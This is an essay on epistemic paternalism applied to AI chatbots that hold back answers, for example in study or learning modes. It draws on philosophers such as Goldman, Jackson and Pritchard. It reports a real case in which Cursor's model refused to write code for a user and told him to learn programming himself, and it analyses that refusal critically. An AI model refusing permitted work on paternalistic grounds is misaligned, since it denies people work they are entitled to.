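# Epistemic paternalism and AI systems that withhold answers to make users think

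## Epistemic paternalism and the AI tools that hold back answers

Several AI chatbots now have a setting that makes them respond to a request for an answer with a question. When a student types in an equation and asks for the solution, the chatbot asks her what she would try first, even though it could give her the solution immediately. The companies behind these settings say that they help people learn, and they may well be right. Still, somebody decided that the student would be better off without the answer for a while.

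Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for intentionally and significantly interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Inquiry is whatever a person does to settle a question, such as asking, reading, calculating or testing. An epistemic good is whatever makes a person better off as a knower: true belief, knowledge, understanding or skill in inquiry. A seat-belt law is ordinary paternalism because it protects a driver's body whether or not he wants the protection, whereas epistemic paternalism protects what he knows or how well he reasons.

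### Where the idea comes from

Plato defended a useful lie to the citizens of his ideal city, and John Stuart Mill defended the open exchange of opinions, long before the philosopher Alvin Goldman named epistemic paternalism in a 1991 paper. In Goldman's examples, courts sometimes keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, and scientists run experiments "blind", without knowing which subjects received the treatment. He argued that this deliberate ignorance can benefit the jurors and scientists themselves by shielding them from their own biases. He was partly answering T. M. Scanlon, who in 1972 had objected to this kind of protection on grounds of autonomy. Goldman granted that much depends on who controls the information, how far the control reaches and what rights citizens have against it. Bernal and Axtell (2020) recount the later debate in *Epistemic Paternalism*.

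Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), arguing that people cannot rely on themselves to improve their own thinking and so should accept a general policy of interference, subject to conditions. The 2020 volume edited by Amiel Bernal and Guy Axtell brought together defenders and critics in nineteen chapters on courts, medicine, politics and social media. In it, Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel argue that Facebook's measures against fake news are paternalistic but permissible, while Lee Basham warns that in politics the idea can excuse almost any concealment.

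The definition above follows the one that Bernal and Axtell find on both sides of the debate, though there are rival definitions. On this definition, epistemic paternalism is interference with a person's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. The words "intentionally" and "significantly" narrow the definition so that a crashed server or a two-second pause does not count.

Bernal and Axtell also distinguish two easily confused uses of "epistemic paternalism". The term can mean a practice, or the thesis that some such practices are justified. In the first sense, calling a chatbot's behaviour paternalistic only describes it, and the behaviour may still be defensible.

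Consent is already a problem in Goldman's own examples. A scientist who adopts a blind protocol has agreed not to see certain information because she knows it might distort her judgement. It is hard to see how anyone is being paternalistic towards her under the three-part definition. A student who turns on a setting that holds back answers seems to be in a similar position, unlike a student whose school turned it on for her.

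### A guided exchange, turn by turn

A guided mode is a chatbot setting that leads the user towards an answer with questions and hints instead of stating it. Suppose a pupil asks for the solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. In ordinary chat, the chatbot would reply that x is 2 or 3, probably with the working. In a guided mode, it asks which two numbers multiply to 6 and add up to −5. The pupil offers −1 and −6. The chatbot confirms that the product is right, points out that the sum is −7, and suggests she try another pair. She finds −2 and −3. The chatbot then asks her to rewrite the equation as a product of two brackets, and asks what must be true of two numbers whose product is zero. She sees that one of the brackets must be zero, so x is 2 or 3. Finally, the chatbot gives her x² − 7x + 12 = 0 to try without hints.

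She ends up with the same two numbers that ordinary chat would have printed at the start. The hope is that she has also gained understanding, which means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases, and not merely knowing that it is so. A classmate who copied the answer knows the solution of one equation. If the exchange worked, the pupil can solve the next one too. (Whether such exchanges do work is an empirical matter, and an invented pupil always learns.)

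Throughout the exchange, the chatbot was withholding. Withholding means not giving an answer the system could give, so a chatbot that cannot solve the equation is not withholding. It can range from a short delay, through hints and questions in place of answers, to outright refusal.

The exchange was also an example of scaffolding, which is help that leaves part of the work to the learner and shrinks as the learner improves. The learner got hints on the first equation and none on the second. Companies use the word more loosely. In OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), "scaffolded responses" are responses that organise information into easy sections. That may be good writing, but a tidy and complete answer leaves the reader nothing to do, and the help doesn't shrink as the reader improves.

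An override lets the user get the full answer at once. It might be a button, a switch that turns off the guided mode, or the words "just tell me", though the system may not act on them. Tessl, a site that catalogues instruction files for AI systems, lists one for Claude called *learn*, from a UnicomAI repository. The file prescribes one question and one small piece of help per turn. In a long passage on learners who push back, it instructs the model to do the first step for a learner who is really stuck, then let her carry on. If she is merely impatient, the model should give a more direct hint but still leave the last step to her. It should answer directly if she mentions a deadline at the outset, but usually treat a deadline she mentions only after the questions have started as impatience.

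That is a lot of judgement to base on a few typed lines. It also means that an impatient learner cannot override these instructions within the conversation, although she can still get the answer by leaving the mode, if she is able to.

### The modes that launched in 2025

Three large AI companies released guided modes within about four months. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was first. It announced Learning mode on 2 April 2025 in *Introducing Claude for Education*, as part of a product for universities. Its sample replies were "How would you approach this problem?" and "What evidence supports your conclusion?" Muhammad Salman, a student at Northeastern University, one of the first campuses to sign up, compares the mode with ordinary chat in *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, a guide for his fellow students. In ordinary chat, a question about the derivative of ln(x) gets the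 answer 1/x, while Learning mode is more likely to reply with "What rule applies here?" Learning mode still provides flashcards or a formula sheet if a student explicitly asks for them.

In August 2025 Anthropic opened the mode to all users as one of several "styles" in a menu. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported that they could turn it off at any time. By mid-2026 the company was replacing that menu with "skills", packages of instructions that a user adds to an account. Learning is still available as a skill, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*. The user has to find it in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation, so nobody is likely to turn it on by accident.

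OpenAI launched study mode for ChatGPT on 29 July 2025, with Socratic questions, hints and quizzes. Users could turn it on or off during a conversation. The mode ran on custom system instructions, text from the company that steers the model's replies, which OpenAI had written with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. Only these instructions differed from ordinary chat, so the model could draw on the same knowledge in both modes. OpenAI chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently and make mistakes. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and advises users who would rather have hints to ask for them.

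Most people can leave study mode by deleting the Study icon from the message box, but for some users, someone else manages the setting. In some workspaces of ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, an administrator can require study mode for regular conversations, and the control for choosing it then disappears. A parent with a linked teenage account can set "study hours", during which eligible new conversations start in study mode. OpenAI tells users in these situations to contact the parent or administrator. Neither arrangement covers Projects (folders of related chats) or GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot).

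Google's version, Guided Learning, arrived in its Gemini chatbot on 6 August 2025. At the launch, Heymans (2025) explained in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that it asks probing, open-ended questions and breaks problems into steps. Google had been training a family of models, LearnLM, specifically for teaching, because its researchers found that better prompting alone did not produce a good learning tool. The team also instructed the model to guide users to a homework answer instead of giving it directly, according to Meares (2025) in *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*.

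Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* says that users choose Guided Learning before typing a question. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* described the mode at launch as a toggle in the prompt box. Teachers can post a link to the mode in Google Classroom, the company's software for schools. But Google's launch notice to administrators of school and company accounts, which Devicebase reposted, said the new learning features had no administrator controls.

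Most adults who use a guided mode, then, chose it and can turn it off. The awkward cases are when someone else chose it for them, or when an ordinary tool starts acting like a tutor though nobody asked it to.

### The pupil and the subscriber

Two cases will test the arguments, and the first is invented. A 15-year-old uses a chatbot through her school account and asks it to solve a quadratic equation from her homework. The school's administrator has turned on a guided mode for every pupil. The girl did not choose this mode, was not consulted about it, and cannot turn it off. The chatbot could solve the equation at once, but instead it asks her how she would begin.

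The other case starts from a real complaint, *Cursor told me I should learn coding* (2025), which a user called janswist posted in March 2025 on the forum of Cursor, a programming tool in which an AI model writes and edits code. Janswist had installed Cursor the day before, on a trial of the paid plan, and had between 750 and 800 lines of code when the tool stopped producing more. Inquirer's *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) printed the reply: "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work". The code was for fading skid marks in a racing game, and the reply told janswist to develop the logic without help in order to understand the system. Futurism called this a "patronizing career recommendation". Later in the thread, janswist turned out to be a senior developer who had never made a game and wanted to see how the tool worked.

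Cursor does not appear to have adopted a policy of withholding code to make users understand their own work. A reply in the same thread, from someone writing on Cursor's behalf, pointed out that janswist had apparently used the "Quick Question" feature, where Cursor instructs the model to answer only in text and never write code. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was asked for code it had been told not to write, and its refusal gave the user's own understanding as the reason. The ordinary submit button would probably have produced the code.

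The running case keeps the request and the reply but changes the other details. An adult pays for a coding assistant and asks it for a piece of code. It tells him to write the code himself because he will understand it better that way, and this time the company intended that reply. He never asked for lessons. By contrast, a programmer might turn on a learning mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Tom's Guide's *Claude's new 'learning modes' take on ChatGPT's Study Mode* noted that users can write parts of the code themselves. That programmer also does work the tool could have done, but he chose to do it.

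The teacher already knows that x is 2 or 3 and sets the exercise so that the pupil will learn by working it out. The subscriber wants a working program, and learning to write it may be worth something to him or nothing. The *learn* file draws a similar line. It tells the model not to write a function that a course has assigned, but where there is no professor and no grade, it says that "withholding a working answer from them on principle is just unhelpfulness". That seems a sensible starting point, though it is an instruction and not an argument. It also leaves open what to do about a pupil who already understands quadratics, or a subscriber who will be in trouble next month if he does not understand his own code.

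The first question in either case is whether it is paternalism at all. If the user agreed, or nobody interfered, the objection has to be a different one. The second question is what good the user is supposed to gain by working the answer out. Courts, teachers and doctors have controlled information for much longer than chatbots have, and their practice gives some idea of what people accept and what goes wrong. The next questions are what would justify interference without consent and whether withholding improves learning, since a justification based on the user's own good fails if the user doesn't benefit. If some withholding is still justified, the remaining questions are whether to use delay, hints or refusal, and whose consent is needed.

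## Is a withheld answer paternalistic? Four questions to ask

Goldman originally defined epistemic paternalism as controlling the evidence another person will use to settle a question, and keeping part of it back so that she is more likely to believe the truth about that question. A judge who hides a defendant's criminal record from the jury fits this definition well, but a chatbot that hides the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 from the pupil does not. Showing her the roots would be the surest way to give her a true belief about them, and keeping them back slightly raises the chance that she hands in the wrong pair.

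Philosophers have since widened the definition, and it now covers the pupil. In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* (2021), Elizabeth Jackson works through four versions and gives a reason for each change.

### How the definition grew

Goldman's wording presupposes veritism, the view that having true beliefs and avoiding false ones is the only fundamental epistemic good. Because veritism is controversial, Jackson replaces the aim of true belief with the person's "own epistemic good", whatever that includes. The understanding that a guided mode is supposed to produce can then count as part of that good.

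She also thinks that withholding evidence is only one way to interfere. Someone can tell a friend the ending of a film after the friend asked not to hear it, even though this gives the friend another true belief. A teacher can steer a class towards the simpler theory by praising simplicity and never mentioning explanatory power. Emma Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* (2018), lists disclosing, withholding, deceiving and coercing as ways to interfere. Her example of deception is teaching students that Newtonian mechanics is the complete account of motion because they will then find quantum mechanics easier. Her example of coercion is a gunman who orders his victim to believe that the prime minister is a clone. The victim can't believe this on command but may well agree to read the literature on it.

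Giving an answer can be paternalistic too. Michel Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* (2018), describes a professor who advises a young mathematician to work through a solved problem from scratch, forgets her advice, and a week later tells him the solution before he can speak. A company would do something similar if it made its chatbot give full solutions to users who had asked only for hints, because it thought they would learn more that way.

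Jackson's description of interfering with inquiry is close to the definition of epistemic paternalism that Ahlstrom-Vij gave in 2013. He set three conditions: the practice interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit, it does so without consulting them, and its purpose is to make them epistemically better off. The third condition concerns only the purpose, so a guided mode can be paternalistic even if it doesn't work. As Croce notes, an interference that helps nobody may be unjustified, but it is still paternalistic.

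Jackson objects to the term "consulting". Suppose a teacher asks a student whether he may interfere with her research, she says no, and he does it anyway. He has consulted her, yet this looks like a clear case of paternalism, so Jackson requires that consent be absent instead. The counterexample loses some force because Eve Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, reports that Ahlstrom-Vij already covers people whom the interferer asks and then ignores. "Consent" is still the safer word, because a school could survey its pupils, learn that most dislike the guided mode, turn it on anyway, and truthfully say it had consulted them.

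A hypothetical case prompted the last change. Someone publishes a book on the philosophy of mind, a professor assigns it, and the students learn a great deal from it. Some change their views radically. None of them consented to the author's writing it. The author has affected their inquiry and they are better off, but it would be odd to call the author a paternalist.

Jackson tries several repairs. She argues that paternalism has to be intentional, since otherwise we would be paternalistic whenever we failed to tell someone something useful, which we do constantly. But the book's author probably did mean to improve somebody's thinking. The author can still be paternalistic without having a particular student in mind, just as a government that walls off a dangerous stretch of a mountain hike is paternalistic towards hikers it has never heard of. Perhaps the students consented by enrolling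 or by taking the book off a library shelf, or perhaps writing a book isn't much of an interference. Interferences range from a neighbour telling you more about his day than you wanted to know, through pamphlets and slanted lectures, to threats and brainwashing.

She therefore adds "intentionally" and "significantly", which brings her to the definition given at the outset. She worries that "significant" and "consent" are still too vague, and they are, but the definition is good enough to yield four questions about a withheld answer:

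1. Did somebody intend the withholding?
2. Does it significantly interfere with the user's inquiry?
3. Is the user's consent absent?
4. Is the aim the user's own epistemic good?

Only a case with four yeses is epistemic paternalism.

### Who intended it?

The real Cursor reply reads like paternalism, but it apparently came from a text-only instruction, and nobody at the company seems to have cared whether janswist learned to program skid marks. Unless one credits the model with its own intentions, the reply was accidental, though it included a paternalistic excuse. In the running case, the company does intend the reply, which is why that case is worth arguing about.

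Intent is easier to judge in guided modes, because somebody wrote instructions for them or trained a model to teach. It is harder to judge when a model picks up the habit of withholding answers in training without anyone choosing it. If the company notices that its model has started setting people exercises, likes the effect and leaves it alone, the withholding looks intentional from then on.

### Can a company interfere by staying silent?

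A company might argue that when its chatbot withholds an answer, it is only declining to help, so the question of paternalism doesn't arise. It could say that it owes nobody the roots of a quadratic, and that the user can still open a textbook or try another chatbot. Similarly, a passenger who spots the answer to a stranger's crossword clue and keeps quiet has not interfered with the stranger's inquiry, because the stranger can carry on exactly as before.

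I don't think this can be right as a general rule, though it is right about some cases.

Croce's formulation of epistemic paternalism covers omissions as well as actions. One of his examples is a teacher who doesn't give a student the tools for a geometry problem, so that she will develop analytical skills. The teacher plausibly differs from the passenger because helping is the teacher's job, and the student came to class relying on that help.

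Payment can put a company in the teacher's position. The subscriber chose this assistant over its rivals, pays for it because it writes code, and planned his work around it. When it withholds the code, he gets less than he paid for and has to find another tool or take the lesson. Forcing him to inquire is also a way of deciding how he inquires, even if, as the company could object, he only wanted a program and was not inquiring into anything. Bullock treats playing physics lectures to a sleeper who has no interest in physics as epistemic paternalism.

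Reliance might create a claim even without payment. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) draws on the extended-mind thesis, the idea that a resource can count as part of a person's thinking if it is always to hand and serves the same function as an internal thought process. On that basis, the paper argues that whoever unilaterally constrains the "cognitive environments users have come to rely upon" owes them an account of the intervention, its justification and the process for consenting to it or contesting it. A company can owe users this account without owing them the answer. The argument also depends on settled use, and Janswist had installed Cursor only the day before, too recently for it to have become part of anyone's thinking.

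The pupil has paid nothing, and her school may never have promised her answers. But an administrator acted to withhold them, by changing a setting and locking it. How much that interferes with her depends on what else she can use. She has lost very little if she has an ordinary chatbot on her phone, and more if her school account is her only access.

The company's objection also does not excuse lying. A passenger who owes the stranger nothing still interferes if he falsely tells her that the clue has no solution.

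It is still unclear how much interference counts as significant. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) lists the optimal amount of cognitive "friction" among its open questions, and nobody has set a threshold, such as a number of seconds or hints. Kitsik's test is easier to apply, although she devised it for a narrower class of practices. She asks whether a person could reasonably regard the practice as an intrusion on their right to govern their own beliefs. She thinks they could when the interferer exercises significant control but could have informed or persuaded them openly instead. The coding assistant could have written the code and added that the subscriber should understand one particular function before building on it, so his annoyance is reasonable.

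### Whose competence, whose benefit, which motives

Bullock borrows three distinctions from the older debate about paternalism, and they separate cases that the four questions lump together.

Hard paternalism overrides a competent person's choice, while soft paternalism acts for someone judged unable to decide the matter. It is soft paternalism for an arithmetic tutor to give a seven-year-old hints instead of answers, but hard paternalism for a coding assistant to do the same to a professional programmer.

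Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, doubts that the line is so clear. He imagines a brilliant MIT student encountering Hilbert's third problem for the first time. The professor doesn't mention that mathematicians solved it long ago, because she thinks he will learn more by struggling with it. The student is a capable adult, but he presumably can't tell whether the struggle or the solution would do him more good. Croce concludes that the student may lack the competence to make this decision, and admits he has no ready-made way to decide where the line is.

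Few learners know in advance what they will learn by struggling with a problem. If that makes them incompetent to choose, a company can call withholding answers from nearly any adult soft paternalism, including the subscriber. A more modest standard is whether the person knows what he wants the answer for and can weigh what he gives up by getting it. The subscriber meets that standard, but the 15-year-old is harder to classify, because she knows when her homework is due but may have little idea how much algebra she will need for next year's course.

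Direct paternalism interferes with the person it is meant to benefit, and indirect paternalism interferes with one person to benefit others. A guided mode that makes a pupil do her own factorising is direct. A chatbot's refusal to tell the quickest pupil in a group exercise the answer, so that the other four have time to think, is indirect. Strictly, the indirect version fails Jackson's requirement that the aim be the person's *own* epistemic good. It is also in tension with the improvement condition that Bullock herself quotes, which is about benefiting "those interfered with".

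Paternalism is unmixed if its motives are purely epistemic, and mixed if it also has non-epistemic ones. A company that builds a guided mode both to help pupils learn and to win school contracts has mixed motives. An unmixed case would be a retired philosopher who runs a free chatbot about whether numbers exist, and who makes it withhold his favourite argument only so that visitors will reconstruct it and understand it better.

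### Eight cases

The table applies the four questions to some common kinds of withholding. Where a case depends on details, the entry is based on typical details.

| Case | Intended? | Significant interference? | Consent absent? | For the user's own epistemic good? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal, such as for a nerve-agent recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it protects other people | Not paternalism |
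| Refusal to protect exam fairness | Yes | Yes | Usually | No, it protects other candidates and the examiner | Not paternalism |
| Guided mode the user chose | Yes | Slight, if she can leave | No | Yes | Not paternalism |
| Guided mode set by default, with an easy override | Yes | Slight | Partly | Yes, at least in part | Borderline |
| Answer cut short to prolong the chat | Yes | Varies | Yes | No, it serves the company | Not paternalism |
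| Tool that pretends not to know, so that the user will think | Yes | Yes, by deception | Yes | Yes | Epistemic paternalism |
| The pupil | Yes | Yes, if she has few alternatives | Yes, on her part | Yes, if learning is the school's main aim | Epistemic paternalism: direct, probably mixed, arguably soft |
| The subscriber | Yes | Yes, he paid for code | Yes | Yes, if the company means what its tool tells him | Epistemic paternalism: direct and hard |

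Some safety refusals are paternalistic in the ordinary sense. A chatbot that won't tell an adult how much of a drug he can take protects his body but leaves him knowing less about pharmacology than an answer would. The nerve-agent refusal isn't paternalism of any kind.

The exam case is slightly odd because withholding the answer serves an epistemic good, but for the examiner rather than the candidate. Examiners use exams to find out what candidates know, and the results become unreliable if a chatbot supplies the answers. The candidate may even learn something from the forbidden answer.

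With the default mode, the chatbot has to open in one mode or another. Jackson makes a similar point about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that make the better option likelier. A cafeteria must put some food at eye level, and a speaker must put some facts first, so they might as well choose what is best for people. She regards such "epistemic nudges" as one of the rare forms of epistemic paternalism that may be morally justified. The comparison holds only as long as the override is easy to find. If the user has to search three menus for it, the company has done more than pick a starting point. (What a user agrees to by leaving a default alone is a question about valid consent.)

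Pretending not to know an answer is worse than openly refusing to give it, even when both are meant to teach the same lesson. A user who is refused can argue, use the override or go elsewhere, but a user who believes the tool has no answer has no reason to try any of these.

### When the company has other motives

The table's entries about aims are the least certain, because Jackson doubts that people often interfere purely to improve someone's knowledge. Goldman's examples don't fit that description well. Schools don't give drug pushers equal time in health classes, mainly because adults want children not to take drugs. Regulators stop false advertising because they care what people end up buying. The judge wants the jury to convict the guilty and free the innocent. If false beliefs would somehow lead the jurors to the just verdict, Jackson suspects the judge might withhold evidence even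 if that left them knowing less.

This leaves Jackson with a dilemma. If epistemic paternalism requires a purely epistemic motive, it almost never happens, yet philosophers have written a lot about it. If a partly epistemic motive is enough, it is unclear what separates it from ordinary paternalism. Ahlstrom-Vij's definition allows mixed motives. Jackson mentions two intermediate options, that the epistemic reason must outweigh the others or that it must be enough to move the interferer by itself. She provisionally excludes acts whose main motive is not epistemic.

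On the strictest reading, no commercial guided mode is epistemic paternalism, because the company also wants to sell it. On the loosest, one sincere teacher on the design team might be enough to make it so. Jackson's exclusion of mainly non-epistemic motives seems the most sensible of these readings, and her example of the judge suggests a way to apply it. If the company would keep the mode even after finding that pupils learned nothing from it, because schools went on buying it, then learning was not the main motive.

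Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can look at what the company measures. A company that wants pupils to learn has a reason to test them later without the chatbot. A company that tracks only conversation length probably has another goal. Their chatbots may look the same on screen, since "Do you want to try the next step?" could come from a patient tutor or from a product team with an engagement target.

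The pupil's case is more complicated because her school, rather than the company that built the guided mode, imposed it on her. If the school mainly wants her to understand algebra, its decision is epistemic paternalism. If it mainly wants to stop pupils from copying their homework and getting marks they haven't earned, the case is closer to the exam refusal, and the school should defend the lock on grounds of fairness instead of telling her it's for her own good.

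A company that withholds answers mainly to make money fails the motive test, so it is not an epistemic paternalist, but it also can't defend itself by saying it acted for the user's sake. A commercial motive doesn't show that the user is worse off, since a tutor who cares only about his fee can still teach algebra well. Jackson distinguishes the reasons that motivate someone to interfere from the reasons that would justify interfering.

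## What a person gains by working out an answer

If a school locks a pupil's chatbot into guided mode for her own good, it should be able to say what she gains. She gets the roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 later, may be less sure of them, and spends part of her evening on the exercise. The gain has to make up for these drawbacks, and philosophers disagree about what it could be.

### Counting true beliefs

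Gains and losses are easiest to calculate under veritism, the view that evidence, reliable methods and good explanations matter only because they lead to true beliefs. On this view, a chatbot that withholds a true answer causes a loss, which the pupil's later true beliefs have to make up for.

Belief comes in degrees, so a veritist can score the pupil by her confidence in the right answer, from 0 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts at 0.3. Being told the answer raises her score to 0.95. Working it out raises it only to 0.8, because she may have made a mistake, but the practice also adds 0.2 to her score on each of ten later problems. Compared with telling her, withholding the answer lowers her score by 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15 now but adds a total of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 across the later problems.

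That is a net gain of 1.85, but only if she works on the later problems without help. If the chatbot is always available and will answer, she can reach 0.95 on all ten by asking, whether or not she did the first one herself. The gain of 2.0 disappears but the loss of 0.15 remains, so the veritist should tell her the answer every time.

Most people are somewhere in between. If p is the chance that a person will face any given later problem without the chatbot, her expected gain is 2.0 × p, which exceeds 0.15 once p is above 0.075. A pupil who sits exams without her phone is well above that threshold, but the subscriber may not be, because he has his assistant open whenever he programs.

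A student's ability to solve quadratics could still be useful when she has a chatbot, because the chatbot can be wrong. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should usually defer to a system with a well-established advantage over them. They should not defer if the question lies outside the system's proven field, if the system keeps making errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have evidence that it probably overlooked. A student who can't solve quadratics would struggle to find such evidence about one. How useful the skill is depends on how often the chatbot errs, which is probably not often on school quadratics.

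The score also gives every truth the same value, which a veritist doesn't have to accept. The subscriber needs his code, but nobody needs the roots of an equation that a teacher made up for homework, so the pupil's loss of 0.15 may hardly count.

### Pritchard's argument for understanding

Suppose a chatbot is always available, and a pupil gets through school with every answer right but no idea why any of them is right. A veritist who scores her only on correct answers would have no complaint, but her mathematics teacher would object that she doesn't understand them.

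Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, tries to explain what a person misses when she doesn't work out an answer herself, without refuting veritism. He separates something's epistemic value from its overall value. Two identical cups of good coffee are equally good even if only one came from a reliable machine. For the same reason, a veritist seems bound to say that knowledge is no better than a lucky true belief. Pritchard replies that this concerns only epistemic value. Knowledge or understanding may still be worth more in some other way, for instance because it is useful or part of a good life.

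He needs this wider kind of value because paternalism costs people some of their liberty. A great memory for trains makes someone a good train-spotter, but nobody would restrict a person's freedom to give him one. If true belief were good only by the standards of its own domain, it would be an equally poor reason to interfere. Pritchard thinks there is a plausible case that true belief is good in the wider sense, but he puts more weight on understanding. His argument runs as follows:

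1. An achievement is a success that a person owes to her own ability. A *strong* achievement also takes significant skill or overcomes a significant obstacle. Raising an arm isn't normally a strong achievement, but it might be for someone recovering from surgery on that arm.
2. Strong achievements have final value, which means that they are worth having for their own sake, as part of a good life.
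3. Intellectual achievements are no exception.
4. Understanding why something is so always involves a strong intellectual achievement. Knowing it doesn't.
5. So understanding has a final value that knowledge gained by being told may lack.

For the second step, Pritchard imagines a life full of successes that all came from luck, and another whose achievements were all trivial. Both seem impoverished. For the fourth, he imagines a child whose house has burned down. A parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire, so the child now knows the cause. But unless he has some idea of how faulty wiring can start a fire, he doesn't understand why the house burned down. Sherlock Holmes might understand at a glance, but only because he is so skilled.

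The thought experiments in the second step of Pritchard's argument are about whole lives, and a life without hard-won successes does seem a poor one. It doesn't follow that each success matters much, and Pritchard grants that other considerations can outweigh the value of any particular success. His argument therefore gives more support to a school that wants five years of mathematics to involve some real thinking than to a company that refuses one request for code.

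The fourth step is more doubtful. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett describes coming home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog nibbling on a scrap of it. You understand at once why the pillow is ruined, but this seems too easy to count as an achievement. If he is right, only difficult understanding has the special value, and quadratics are probably difficult enough for a 15-year-old first learning them.

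Guidance also raises a problem about credit, because a strong achievement has to be due to the learner's own ability. In the guided exchange about the roots, the chatbot supplied the key idea when it asked for two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to −5, and the pupil did the arithmetic. A guided mode that cuts every problem into steps this small may leave her with less of an achievement than its designers suppose.

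### Three kinds of paternalist

Pritchard also uses the distinction between epistemic value and overall value to separate three kinds of paternalism. In his example, someone might subtly steer people past their biases, without asking them, when they make decisions that affect their finances in old age. The pupil's school would work equally well as an example.

If a school wants a student to understand quadratics only so that she passes her exams, its paternalism is quasi-epistemic, because understanding is a means to something else. Pritchard sets such cases aside because they raise no special question about knowledge.

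Robust epistemic paternalism promotes true belief or understanding purely because it is epistemically good. A school that accepted this view would keep answers locked even if understanding quadratics brought the pupil no other benefit, as long as the lock didn't unduly undermine her autonomy. This is the hardest kind to defend, because the school has to show that a purely epistemic good can outweigh some loss of her freedom.

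Modest epistemic paternalism also promotes the epistemic good for its own sake, but it allows that the good may be more than epistemic. The school might think that understanding some mathematics makes a person's life fuller. Pritchard finds this kind much easier to defend, provided the pupil gains understanding and not just more true beliefs. The school would still have to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

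Real schools presumably have all of these motives in some mixture, but the difference matters when they judge the results. A school that mainly wants better exam marks should drop the lock if marks don't improve, whereas a modest paternalist should worry if marks improve but no student can explain an answer. A company that withholds answers from the subscriber because it expects him to fix bugs faster has a quasi-epistemic motive. It will have trouble persuading him if its reason is instead that understanding skid marks is part of a flourishing life.

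As Pritchard points out, promoting true belief can also conflict with promoting understanding. Suppose the pupil rightly trusts factorising, which works for everything on her worksheet. The chatbot could show her x² − 5x + 5 = 0, where no two whole numbers multiply to 5 and add up to −5. That might shake her trust in the method, so someone who cares only about her true beliefs this week has a reason to hide the equation. But she won't understand what factorising is for until she has met one like it, so a modest paternalist would show it to her.

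### Whether anyone can pass understanding on

Philosophers call it "testimony" when you learn something because someone said so. Most agree that testimony can pass on knowledge, but many, including Alison Hills and Linda Zagzebski, deny that it can pass on understanding. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills discusses the idea that you should not simply trust what others say about right and wrong, because you should try to gain moral understanding of your own. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* argues that testimony cannot pass on understanding of a whole subject.

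Hills holds that understanding why something is so gives you a kind of control over the reason for it, and she lists six abilities that make up this control. Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2015), reproduces the list in order to argue against her conclusion. For the pupil's equation, the reason is that it factorises as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. A pupil who understands this can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why the roots are 2 and 3;
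2. give the explanation in her own words;
3. conclude from the factorised form that the roots are 2 and 3;
4. conclude from (x − 3)(x − 4) = 0 that the roots of that equation are 3 and 4;
5. give the factorisation as the reason when someone tells her the roots;
6. do the same for x² − 7x + 12 = 0.

A classmate who copies "2 or 3" from a screen gains none of these abilities. The list is useful to anyone who has to judge whether a pupil has understood something, though the pupil can use the first ability only if somebody gives her an explanation.

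Boyd objects that some understanding is easy. Someone who knows baseball may ask why a pitcher deliberately let a strong hitter walk to first base. If a friend tells her that the next batter is much weaker, she understands immediately, because the new fact fits into connections she has already grasped. How easy this is depends on the person. An experienced boxer may need only to be told how to adapt to a left-handed opponent, and Boyd thinks a student who can factorise simpler expressions may come to understand harder ones by applying her skills to new information. He concedes that understanding a subject like quantum mechanics is not so easy.

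If Boyd is right, withholding answers does the least to protect understanding in people who already know the subject best. Janswist, the Cursor user who turned out to be a senior developer, could probably have read the missing code and understood it immediately.

Hazlett criticises the arguments on Hills's side more generally. He thinks the abilities on a list like hers are consequences of understanding, not parts of it. You can explain climate change because you understand it, so someone may be able to give you the understanding even if nobody can give you the ability to explain it. He also doubts that abilities always come from practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test how well done meat is by comparing it with the muscle below their thumb, which firms up as they touch the thumb with more fingers. People can do this on their first try. But this ability is very simple, and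 few people would learn to factorise from one such tip.

His best point is that explaining is different from telling. Explanations use comparisons, and the hearer can interrupt, but philosophers who deny that testimony passes on understanding tend to picture a speaker who asserts a sentence and a hearer who believes it. Hitchcock is supposed to have explained suspense by comparing a bomb under a table that goes off, which is surprise, with one that doesn't, which is suspense. A chatbot that prints "x = 2 or x = 3" has told the pupil something, but it only starts explaining if it then answers her questions about why the brackets matter.

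### Does she have to go without the answer?

Even if Hills and Zagzebski are right that every learner has to do her own understanding, it doesn't follow that a chatbot should hide the roots from the pupil. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) makes this point against Hills about ethics. It grants that testimony gives at best knowledge, but says there is no reason yet to think that people would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. Likewise, the pupil can know that the roots are 2 and 3 and still work out why.

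Pritchard's example of the burnt house is often cited to show the special value of understanding, but it gives little support for withholding answers. The child knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but doesn't understand how. The obvious remedy is to tell him more: a damaged wire can get very hot, and the heat can set fire to the wood around it. No sensible parent would instead withhold the cause and ask him to guess. Pritchard thinks it is better for parents, where they can, to give children what they need to find an answer themselves, such as a reliable source and some help in using it, but he allows that simply telling them the truth is sometimes best.

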